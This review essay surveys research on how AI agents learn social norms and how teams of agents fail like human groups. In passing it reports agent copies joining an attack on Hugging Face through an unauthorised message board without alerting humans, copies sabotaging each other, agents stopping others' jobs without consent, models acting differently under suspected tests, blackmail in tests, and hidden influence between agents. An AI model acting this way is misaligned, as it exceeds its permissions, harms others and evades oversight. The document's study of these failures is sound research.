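*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new care home worker who has to learn unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel and how people queue for snacks. She learns some of them by watching. When she changes the channel during the news, a resident frowns, which is a sanction, a response that discourages a behaviour. A colleague may then explain that interruptions upset this resident, and the explanation helps her with cases nobody has mentioned, such as his radio. After some months she leaves the channel alone even when nobody would notice, which sociologists call internalisation. Talcott Parsons, who built much of his theory on internalisation, held that it makes a society's rules part of a person's personality.

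Children learn norms eagerly, sometimes to excess. If an adult taps a box before opening it, many children will tap it too, even though the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that children copy such steps because they take them to be norms, and that they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside.

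Someone who likes watching the news has a preference, but "Don't change the channel during someone's programme" is a norm, because people expect everyone in the room to follow it and object to a breach even if they don't care for television. Choices alone don't reveal whether a person is acting on a preference or a norm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Developers who train a model on people's choices between answers therefore collect preferences and norms without distinguishing them.

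Following a norm also differs from finding out which norm applies. A worker with a list of house rules only has to follow them. Without a list, she has to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them, and adjust, an ability that an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls normative competence.

### Hadfield's case for shared judgements

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who co-wrote that essay, thinks AI developers have misunderstood how people live together. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that societies rest on shared judgements about what is acceptable, rather than on everyone wanting the same things. Two colleagues may disagree about eating meat and still share an office fridge, because both accept that nobody should eat food with someone else's name on it. People reach such judgements informally, through gossip and disapproval,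 and formally, through courts and other institutions.

*Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes that developers build normatively competent agents and use reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that stand up in social debate. It also proposes that developers set up true jury procedures so that people can oversee model behaviour democratically.

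The case for competence is that norms vary, and they change faster than developers can retrain models. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, mention remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the pandemic. A model that learned mostly from older text might still advise against it. The proposal about justifications seems riskier, because a model rewarded for persuasive justifications could learn to argue well for something it did for quite different reasons, as a lawyer can.

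Hadfield's account is better at explaining how groups coordinate than which groups deserve an AI system's cooperation. For example, a newcomer to a corrupt police unit who correctly works out what the unit punishes will learn to keep quiet about bribes. Juries might help because they bring in judgements from outside the unit.

### What does someone like me do here?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mostly act by working out what a person like them does in a situation like this one. For example, a man at a funeral lowers his voice without weighing the penalty for speaking loudly. Economic theories of norms, by contrast, usually start from what a person wants and treat a sanction as a disadvantage to weigh against it.

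Leibo and colleagues propose a mechanism borrowed from AI. They model each person as having something like a language model in the brain, already full of a culture's habits, which completes a pattern from the current context and from memory. They use this to explain why norms depend on context, have largely arbitrary content, work mostly automatically, can change quickly, and survive through sanctions. In this model, a sanction such as a frown can influence the next action just by becoming part of the context.

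The theory also separates explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. People follow explicit norms by deliberately attending to them, while implicit norms settle into long-term memory with experience. For an AI assistant, the nearest counterparts are a rule in the prompt and a habit learned in training.

Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives matter. They say pattern completion can account for the same behaviour without a modeller specifying in advance what everyone wants, and they prefer it because it is simpler. But if two theories fit the same observations, we can't tell from their simplicity which one describes people. Nor is the theory's good fit with language models evidence that a model of people transfers to AI systems, because its account of people was based on language models.

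In the theory, as in the persona selection model, behaviour depends on who "someone like me" is. The theory also suggests a weakness in systems that only continue patterns, since they might copy whatever people around them often do, whether or not anyone enforces it.

### Can an AI agent learn a norm by watching?

Li and colleagues, who include Hadfield, tested this in a simulated community. An AI agent enters a place such as a café or a clothes shop, drawn on a grid, with six to ten agents in total. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden norm, such as a door that nobody may use or a queue that must zigzag. Agents can break the norm, but a red X then marks the offender for everyone to see. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training text.

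The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then hold its final belief fixed and test the newcomer in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Finished the errand without breaking the norm | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
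| Best human attempts | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was discovering them. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because the researchers kept only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms.

The models also learned differently than people did. Their beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move near members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but revised its belief only when it received a sanction itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and making their own mistakes. Learning as the models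 did would be a problem in a care home, where a robot might have to upset each resident before it learned how to treat them.

Wynn and colleagues, again including Hadfield, studied a community of AI agents that debate exam questions. A newcomer, running on a small Gemma model, gets help from the others only if its messages follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they answer "No response." The newcomer couldn't learn the norm from a record of the last ten debates alone, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. It did much better when the researchers added a component that rewrites its messages to fit the norm.

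The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced, such as an odd symbol or a made-up word. Models that followed the norm better also copied more quirks. This could be sensible caution, because a model that receives "No response" can't tell what was missing, and adding a symbol does no harm. So the researchers made copying more burdensome by limiting messages to 200 words and choosing quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy less when copying is a burden, but the models mostly kept copying. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of them, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

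*NormGym* gives a more favourable result on the same point. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success stayed perfect on six of the eight. A stronger model and a clearer sanction probably both helped. A red X appears right after the offence, whereas colleagues' disapproval is often closer to "No response".

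Training has so far helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on some norms and tested it on other norms from the same family. Practice in choosing permitted actions raised its success rate from zero to 2.0%, while practice in judging other agents' actions left it at zero. Training on both raised it to 13.7%, which would be seven of 51 test runs. Even after both kinds of training, the model hardly changed its beliefs after watching other agents.

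### When researchers supply the norm

Yang, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) reported much better results in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Players lose points for changing speed, gain 50 for passing first and incur a heavy penalty for a collision, so each pair has to settle, without speaking, who gives way.

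Five language models played poorly when they took over for one player in recorded games. Three increased the estimated risk of collision without crossing first more often, while GPT-5.4-Mini yielded too readily. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions didn't solve the problem, and telling them to avoid collisions made them too cautious.

Yang and colleagues then compared the successful and unsuccessful games in a set of 3,456 between people. In successful games, it soon became clear who would go first. One player claimed priority while the other yielded, instead of both racing or both holding back. The player with the advantage in position or speed usually went first. The researchers turned these three principles into explicit guidance for the models, then trained smaller, faster programs on the result so that they could play people in real time. The guided system scored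 nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers did most of the learning, because they found the norms that the models then applied. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly applied the rule it was given in the simulated café. Giving models the norms is still a practical remedy for settings like road crossings, where the same few norms matter every day and someone has the resources to study them. It would be less practical to do this for every care home and office with its own customs.

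### How long does socialisation last?

A worker who moves from a careful employer to a careless one may keep her old standards for years, or only for a week. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this problem mathematically for AI agents. Many copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it reproduce, and the others disappear. The model assumes that each action's chance of being rewarded stays fixed and that the population is very large.

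Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. If a share *f* of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant:

0.8 × log(*f*) + 0.2 × log(1 − *f*)

The population grows fastest when copies choose the task 80% of the time (*f* = 0.8). If every copy chose the task, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct instead. The main result is that the fastest-growing population takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, and never takes an action that is never rewarded. A single copy would succeed more often by always choosing the task (80% of the time) than by following the mixture (68%).

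The result depends on the copies being rewarded or penalised together. If each copy's reward were independent of the others', always choosing the task would be best for the population too. Both kinds of selection occur in practice. A company may withdraw a whole model version after a scandal, while a customer judges only one conversation. Matching is also not always desirable. If one user in five approves of sharing a confidential file, few companies would want an assistant that shares it one time in five. The model also omits the obvious option of asking someone.

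Brennan and colleagues are more persuasive on how agents should weigh tasks against rules. An agent that gives each a fixed weight will break any rule for a valuable enough task, which makes the rule a price, the only form in which Baum and colleagues think reward can teach a norm. Their alternative is an agent that counts. If it has met a situation *n* times, and the task earned the reward in *k* of them, then in the simplest version:

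chance of choosing the task = (1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so a more tempting task doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but later training can. Suppose people have rewarded the agent 100 times for following a rule, and its developers then train it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After *m* rounds there, its chance of breaking the rule is (1 + *m*) / (102 + *m*), which reaches one half after 100 rounds. But an inspector who checked one decision per round would probably see a violation within 12 rounds. If the agent starts with 1,000 good experiences instead, its chance of breaking the rule reaches one half after 1,000 rounds, and the inspector would probably see a violation within 37. More good experience therefore delays the point at which the agent breaks the rule half the time much more than it delays the first violation.

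Memory matters even more, because an agent that moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result will turn to the task within seven rounds, however long people socialised it. Brennan and colleagues found something similar in small neural networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward. A network that kept practising on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 rounds per situation in the task-only environment. Networks that learned only from the latest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds. Developers could apply this by mixing earlier lessons about conduct into later training on tasks.

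Other networks learned by repeating their own rewarded actions, which is closer to how developers use reinforcement learning on assistants. These networks never broke the rule at the levels of temptation they had faced in training. At twice the highest of those levels, they broke it 69% or 83% of the time, depending on whether they had practised on their history. The networks were tiny, though, and Brennan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on a language model.

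A built-in prohibition avoids both lapses and relapse, and Brennan and colleagues recommend it where designers are sure of the rule. But it leaves no way to correct a mistaken rule. If people approve of the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average.

In this model, "socialisation" consists only of rewards and memory, and nobody explains anything. *Value Internalization* (2024) comes a little closer to the psychological idea. A caregiver rewards a simulated agent for moving a boulder out of another agent's way so that the other can reach its goal. The first agent learns to predict the caregiver's approval and uses that prediction as a reward once the caregiver has gone. The agent continued to help in new environments. The danger is that an agent which has misunderstood what the caregiver approves of will go on rewarding itself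 for the wrong behaviour.

### Explaining the rules to a model

Parents and employers usually explain some of their rules, and AI developers have begun to do so too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to revise and compare answers, and the comparisons guide further training. Character training is similar but uses a description of desirable traits. Much of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its guidance, though it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. In it, Anthropic hopes that Claude will internalise its values, meaning that Claude will regard them as its own.

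OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches have become more similar, although OpenAI's is founded on serving human intent and Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own character.

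Edelman and colleagues object that such documents are unstructured text, so a model has to infer how the principles fit together. Their example is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Giving a reason for the rule could help, because a moderator told that the rule exists to stop people demeaning others has grounds to treat a reclaimed slur differently. Reasons do less to answer Hadfield's objection that static documents are insufficient, because no document written in San Francisco will cover the norms around the television in a particular care home.

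There is little evidence that training a model on reasons generalises better than training it on rules or examples. Anthropic's training ended blackmail in its tests, but it combined documents about principles with stories about ethical AI, so the result doesn't settle the question. A cleaner experiment would train three copies of a model on equal amounts of text, one on bare rules, one on examples of compliance, and one on the same rules with reasons. Researchers would then test all three on cases like the reclaimed slur, where a rule's wording and its purpose call for different responses.

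### Has the norm become the model's own?

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) applies Parsons's theory to societies of AI agents and proposes three tests of internalisation. An agent that has internalised a norm should keep to it under pressure, apply it consistently across contexts, and distinguish legitimate norms from mere pressure. Ruan adds that researchers might also look for internalised norms inside a model, which they can't do with people. He presents this as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence so far comes from behaviour.

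Researchers can put pressure on an agent by giving it a task it can't complete without breaking a rule. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes agents that must arrange an urgent journey but may not book air travel, so the right response is to refuse and explain why. It predicts that agents will mistake refusal for failure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the penalty instead. It also measured how often six models complied with a rule worded as information rather than as a command.

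| Model | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96 | 68 | 100 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93 | 40 | 89 | 97 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 0 | 52 | 92 |

In five of these six models, a small fine reduced compliance, as it did among parents at the Haifa day-care centres. Someone who had internalised the rule wouldn't abandon it on learning that the fine for breaking it was small. With no fine, GPT-OSS-120B always complied when the rule was worded as a command and never complied when the wording left it a choice. This is weaker evidence against internalisation, because declining something optional isn't really a violation.

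The evidence on whether models follow norms consistently is mixed. Norms that Claude Opus 5 worked out in one simulated building carried over well to others, with success falling only from 55.3% to 51.3%. But *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often fail to follow their own stated principles. Its method compares a model's stated rules with its behaviour across many requests, then trains the model to bring the two closer together. The training can correct the rules, which makes the model's self-description more accurate, or correct the behaviour. Correcting the behaviour brought models' responses closer to their rules without making them refuse too much. This result doesn't show whether models would keep to those rules when they believed nobody was checking, and several models behave differently when they suspect a test.

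Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to test. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, appeals to community, industry or media norms each produced more compliance in every model than a control condition based on government regulation. The models evidently respond to social expectations. But all these appeals favoured compliance, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if a community wanted them to break a rule. The experiments with zigzag queues and made-up words can't show this either, because in them the right norm is by definition whatever the group enforces. A care robot might learn how the snack queue works from its colleagues' frowns, but if they also frowned on reporting a resident's fall, it would need some other basis for reporting it.

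## Do groups of AI systems fail as groups of people do?

A resident's fall in a care home can go unreported even when nobody disapproves of reporting it. If six staff members hear about the fall, each may assume that another has filled in the form. Social scientists have studied such failures for decades. Companies now run AI agents in teams, and researchers have begun to look for the same failures in these teams.

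### How groups of people go wrong

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. Asch then seated each participant among actors who all gave the same wrong answer aloud, and participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. Some said they had doubted their eyesight, and others said they hadn't wanted to stand out. When one actor gave the right answer, most of the conformity disappeared.

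In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to each other over an intercom, and one of the voices seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended. Only 31% did so if they thought that four others were listening. Darley and Latané's explanation was diffusion of responsibility: people feel less of the duty to act, and less of the blame for not acting, when others could act instead. The victim isn't necessarily worse off, though. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is:

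1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing seven people, after a seal failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that the failure had developed over years. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage by the official procedures and judged the risk acceptable, until damage that should have alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and in her account the disaster did not require anyone to break the rules. Information was also scattered among specialised teams, so few people could see the whole problem.

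### Nine agents and a sepsis detector

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of AI agents is as careful as one agent working alone. In the main task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

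No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that stayed within budget could catch at most half the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model and had the same overall aim. The researchers tried five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

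A second task ranked the models differently, which suggests that more capable models don't consistently make worse teammates. The agents had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation, and again had to balance safety against business goals, here page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third task, writing consulting proposals for clients whose requests were sometimes unethical, teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics, and most other models had smaller gaps. The human pattern therefore transfers to AI teams, but its strength varies by model and task, and developers can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent.

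To find out whether diffusion of responsibility was the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents who noticed the problem left it to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing. Each of these labels needed a supporting quotation. Teams generally tested less, noticed the problem less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did notice.

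The researchers then compared runs in which the agents had behaved alike in these respects. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so testing, noticing and fixing accounted for:

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

On the news task, the same calculation gave 16%, which was not statistically significant. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours. The annotating model also had access to each program's results, which might have influenced its labels.

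The sepsis teams tested their programs less often than an agent working alone, even though a team counted as having tested if any one of its nine members did so. In this respect they did worse than the bystanders in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, where five people together would have been about as likely to help as one person alone.

The reason may be that the coders weren't really bystanders. Each had an assigned job that didn't cover the missed sepsis cases, whereas a student listening to an intercom has no assigned job. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, since developers train models to follow instructions closely and an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do harm. The coders' behaviour resembles Vaughan's account of *Challenger* more than the seizure experiment. We can't tell from the study whether the coders felt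 (or had some equivalent of feeling) less responsible, or were simply doing what they had been told.

The table shows how many points each remedy added to an ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
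| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change anyone's code. First-aid instructors similarly teach people to point at one bystander and tell them to call an ambulance. Having a safety lead worked well on the sepsis task, though better for some models than others, and had almost no effect by itself on the news task. On the consulting task with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's.

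Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Darley and Latané's theory would predict this, because each coder could still leave the problem to the other seven. Reviews by a specialist, a fellow coder or the manager didn't reliably help either, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. The group chat helped some models but not others.

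The specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work seems to have helped for a different reason. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and these behaviours explained only 6% of its benefit on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each coder more cautious about their own part. A team can therefore become safer without anyone taking more responsibility for the whole, which may be why the specification and the lead worked best together.

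### One agent each, or one for everyone

The members of those teams had a common aim, but agents that work for different people often won't. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that had to share something scarce and that each had their own principal, the economists' term for the person an agent acts for. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline. In others, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of people placed a joint food order or booked a trip.

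The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings, with agents able to message each other.

| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers' deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
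| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, one member of each group made a particular request, such as to order only a side dish. Coordinators honoured these requests about twice as often as teams did.

The computing budget produced something like Darley and Latané's result. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, or from about 2.6 agents per team to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so team size may not fully explain the drop. Some agents may also have had good reason to do nothing when the budget was too small for everyone, although the teams' poor scores suggest that the most valuable jobs often didn't benefit.

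Other agents did too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so whether it was a failure depends on whether you judge it by the group's total results or by its effect on the researchers whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

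At the clinic, Opus 5 agents usually failed for reasons other than a lack of communication. They succeeded more often when they couldn't message each other (81.0% compared with 69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and the team failed to book them in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. Many of these agents booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator achieved without these instructions.

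The joint orders failed because the agent that placed the order often hadn't seen the special request. It had nearly always been sent the request, but messages could arrive after it had started to act, so it had the request in view at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. An observer might have mistaken this for indifference to other members of the group. Rerunning the failed Opus 5 runs unchanged fixed 46% of them. Letting only a leader check out fixed hardly more, at 47%, while blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%.

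A leader did help with the computing budget, where nobody was deciding which jobs mattered most. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. For the programmers, telling every Opus 5 agent the order of priority worked about as well as appointing a leader. The results in all four settings could be described as AI agents failing to cooperate, but applying the same remedy to each would have wasted effort.

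### Going along with the majority

Groups can also fail because their members agree too readily. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes simulations in which 50 copies of a model each held one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. One at a time, agents saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose a side. They gave no reasons and had no memory, even of their own last choice.

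Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula. If *m* is the balance of opinion among the agents, from −1 when everyone supports B to +1 when everyone supports A, then:

chance of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (*m* + *h*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the majority influences each agent, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, but if 90% of the group supports B, it chooses A only 8% of the time. A group that starts evenly split will move towards A. A group that starts with 90% support for B will tend to stay there, with about 94% of its members on B, the side they would be less likely to choose alone. When β is 2, *h* has to exceed about 0.27 before such a group reliably moves to A.

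More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B in this way, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy, however many started out in favour of fossil fuels. On a more contested question, a group of 50 switched sides after 35 agents that never changed their minds joined it, and did not switch back after they left. For some questions, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group would be enough.

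"Misalignment" is a strong word for some of these results. It means only that a group ends up on a side it wouldn't have reached from an even start, and one of the choices was between cats and dogs. The agents also had only the list to go on, while Asch's participants could see the right answer and had to contradict a room full of people to give it. Fear of embarrassment is unlikely to explain conformity in an agent with no memory. A text predictor may repeat an opinion because it follows nearly every name in a long list.

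In Asch's experiments, having one ally made it much easier to disagree, but this remedy doesn't seem to carry over either. In the formula, a lone dissenter counts as just one more vote. With the values above, if one of the 49 other agents switches from B to A, the chance that the next agent chooses A rises from 3.9% to 4.6%. Asch's groups were much smaller, so one ally was a larger share of the group, but his participants were also responding to the end of unanimity, which has no special effect in the formula.

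AI agents can change each other's views without mentioning it in their messages. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested four older models in networks of 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from Twitter. One agent had instructions to argue for a policy. After each of ten rounds, the researchers estimated the other agents' views from the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers. These agents also passed the influence on, though they had no instructions to do so. They usually did this after their own views had moved, but seldom mentioned the change in their posts. A company that monitored only what its agents wrote to each other could miss the change. When two agents argued for opposite sides, views ended up much closer to what the model would have said with no discussion, so organised disagreement may be a better remedy than a lone dissenter.

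The closest match to human groups comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Four agents had to make a group decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong candidate, while the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models 17% to 36% of the time. People in such experiments also talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and give up on their own information once the group seems to agree.

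People can put social pressure on models too. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that classic persuasion cues increased three reasoning models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that aligned systems can form harmful collectives, and that even an aligned collective can harm the society around it. The experiments with teams support the first claim, but they also suggest that the way a team is organised can restore much of the safety it loses. The problem therefore calls for improving how teams are managed as well as the models themselves.

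### Are copies of one model a group?

The sociologist Robert Merton defined a group as people who interact in established ways, think of themselves as members, and are regarded as members by others. Left-handed drivers aren't a group in this sense, even if they all make the same mistake at a badly designed junction. Copies of a model that never communicate are more like left-handed drivers than a committee, whether or not they count as separate individuals.

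Identical behaviour among AI agents can look like conformity. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. In another, agents competing for a shared system sent 2.4 million job requests to it, and it accepted 117. Anthropic attributes these failures to conformity, but Asch's theory of conformity doesn't explain them, because the agents didn't need to see a majority to make the same choice. Hiding the agents' choices from each other, a good remedy for conformity, would not have helped.

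Copies that communicate can come much closer to Merton's definition. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents, nearly all of them copies of one research model, communicated on an unauthorised message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of those active at its peak. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their "peers", and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

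Copies of the same model don't always cooperate. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. Copies can also divide up work on their own. When 45 agents searched software for security flaws together, they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

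Many remedies that human institutions use depend on members who differ. A second opinion is valuable because the second doctor may notice what the first one missed. If three reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they are copies of one AI system that always miss the same faults, all three miss it 20% of the time. Majority votes and juries also help less when members make the same mistakes. Giving copies different information makes them differ in one respect, but most groups in the hiring experiment failed to use that information.

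In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, every reviewer ran on the same model as the coders. Shared blind spots may be one reason the reviews did so little, but this is a guess because the study didn't include teams that mixed models. Reviewers running on another developer's model might do better, although models trained on much the same text probably share some blind spots too.

A safety lead can be a copy of the same model as the other agents. The lead on the sepsis task was one, and differed from the other coders only in its responsibilities and its authority to act on them. A rule that blocks checkout until an agent has read its messages also doesn't depend on differences between agents. A company could therefore reasonably use another copy of its existing model as safety lead, but it should get a second opinion from a source other than that model.

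## Where does the analogy between people and AI systems break down?

Developers can run thousands of copies of one AI system, but no human workforce has ever consisted of copies of one person, so nobody needed a theory of how such a workforce would behave. AI systems differ from people in other ways that matter for more than one theory. Their developers can rewrite their dispositions, they don't need food or a salary, they may lack the social instincts that children are born with, and they could one day be far more powerful than the people who oversee them. These differences weaken several theories considerably, but they can also make an overseer's job easier.

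### Motives that developers can edit

Economists who study delegation and crime take people's preferences as given and ask how a different bonus or fine would change their behaviour. AI developers can change a system's preferences directly. If a model flatters its users, developers can retrain it, and the next version may have a different disposition without any change in incentives. Principal-agent theory and deterrence theory are therefore less useful to developers, who have less need for a contract with an agent they can redesign.

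Developers can't edit models very precisely, though. They choose examples and rewards, and training then changes the model in whatever way raises the score, often with side effects. Training on insecure code made some models hostile in unrelated conversations, and steering a model towards calm made it more sycophantic. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) compares this problem with evolution's, treating evolution as a designer while warning that this is only a metaphor. A designer can't list the right response to every situation, because there are far too many, so the creature has to make its own decisions. Giving the creature the designer's goal doesn't work either. For evolution that goal would be reproductive success, and no animal could calculate how every possible action would affect it.

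AI developers have one advantage over evolution. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that natural selection couldn't aim people's motives directly at reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean during pre-training, so developers can target these concepts in later training, although a model can learn what honesty means without being motivated by it.

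Most people who rely on AI can't retrain it, so the older theories still fit their situation. A law firm that pays for access to a model has to accept the model's dispositions, much as it would accept a new partner's. The firm can choose between models, restrict what they may do and check their work, so principal-agent theory describes its position better than the developer's.

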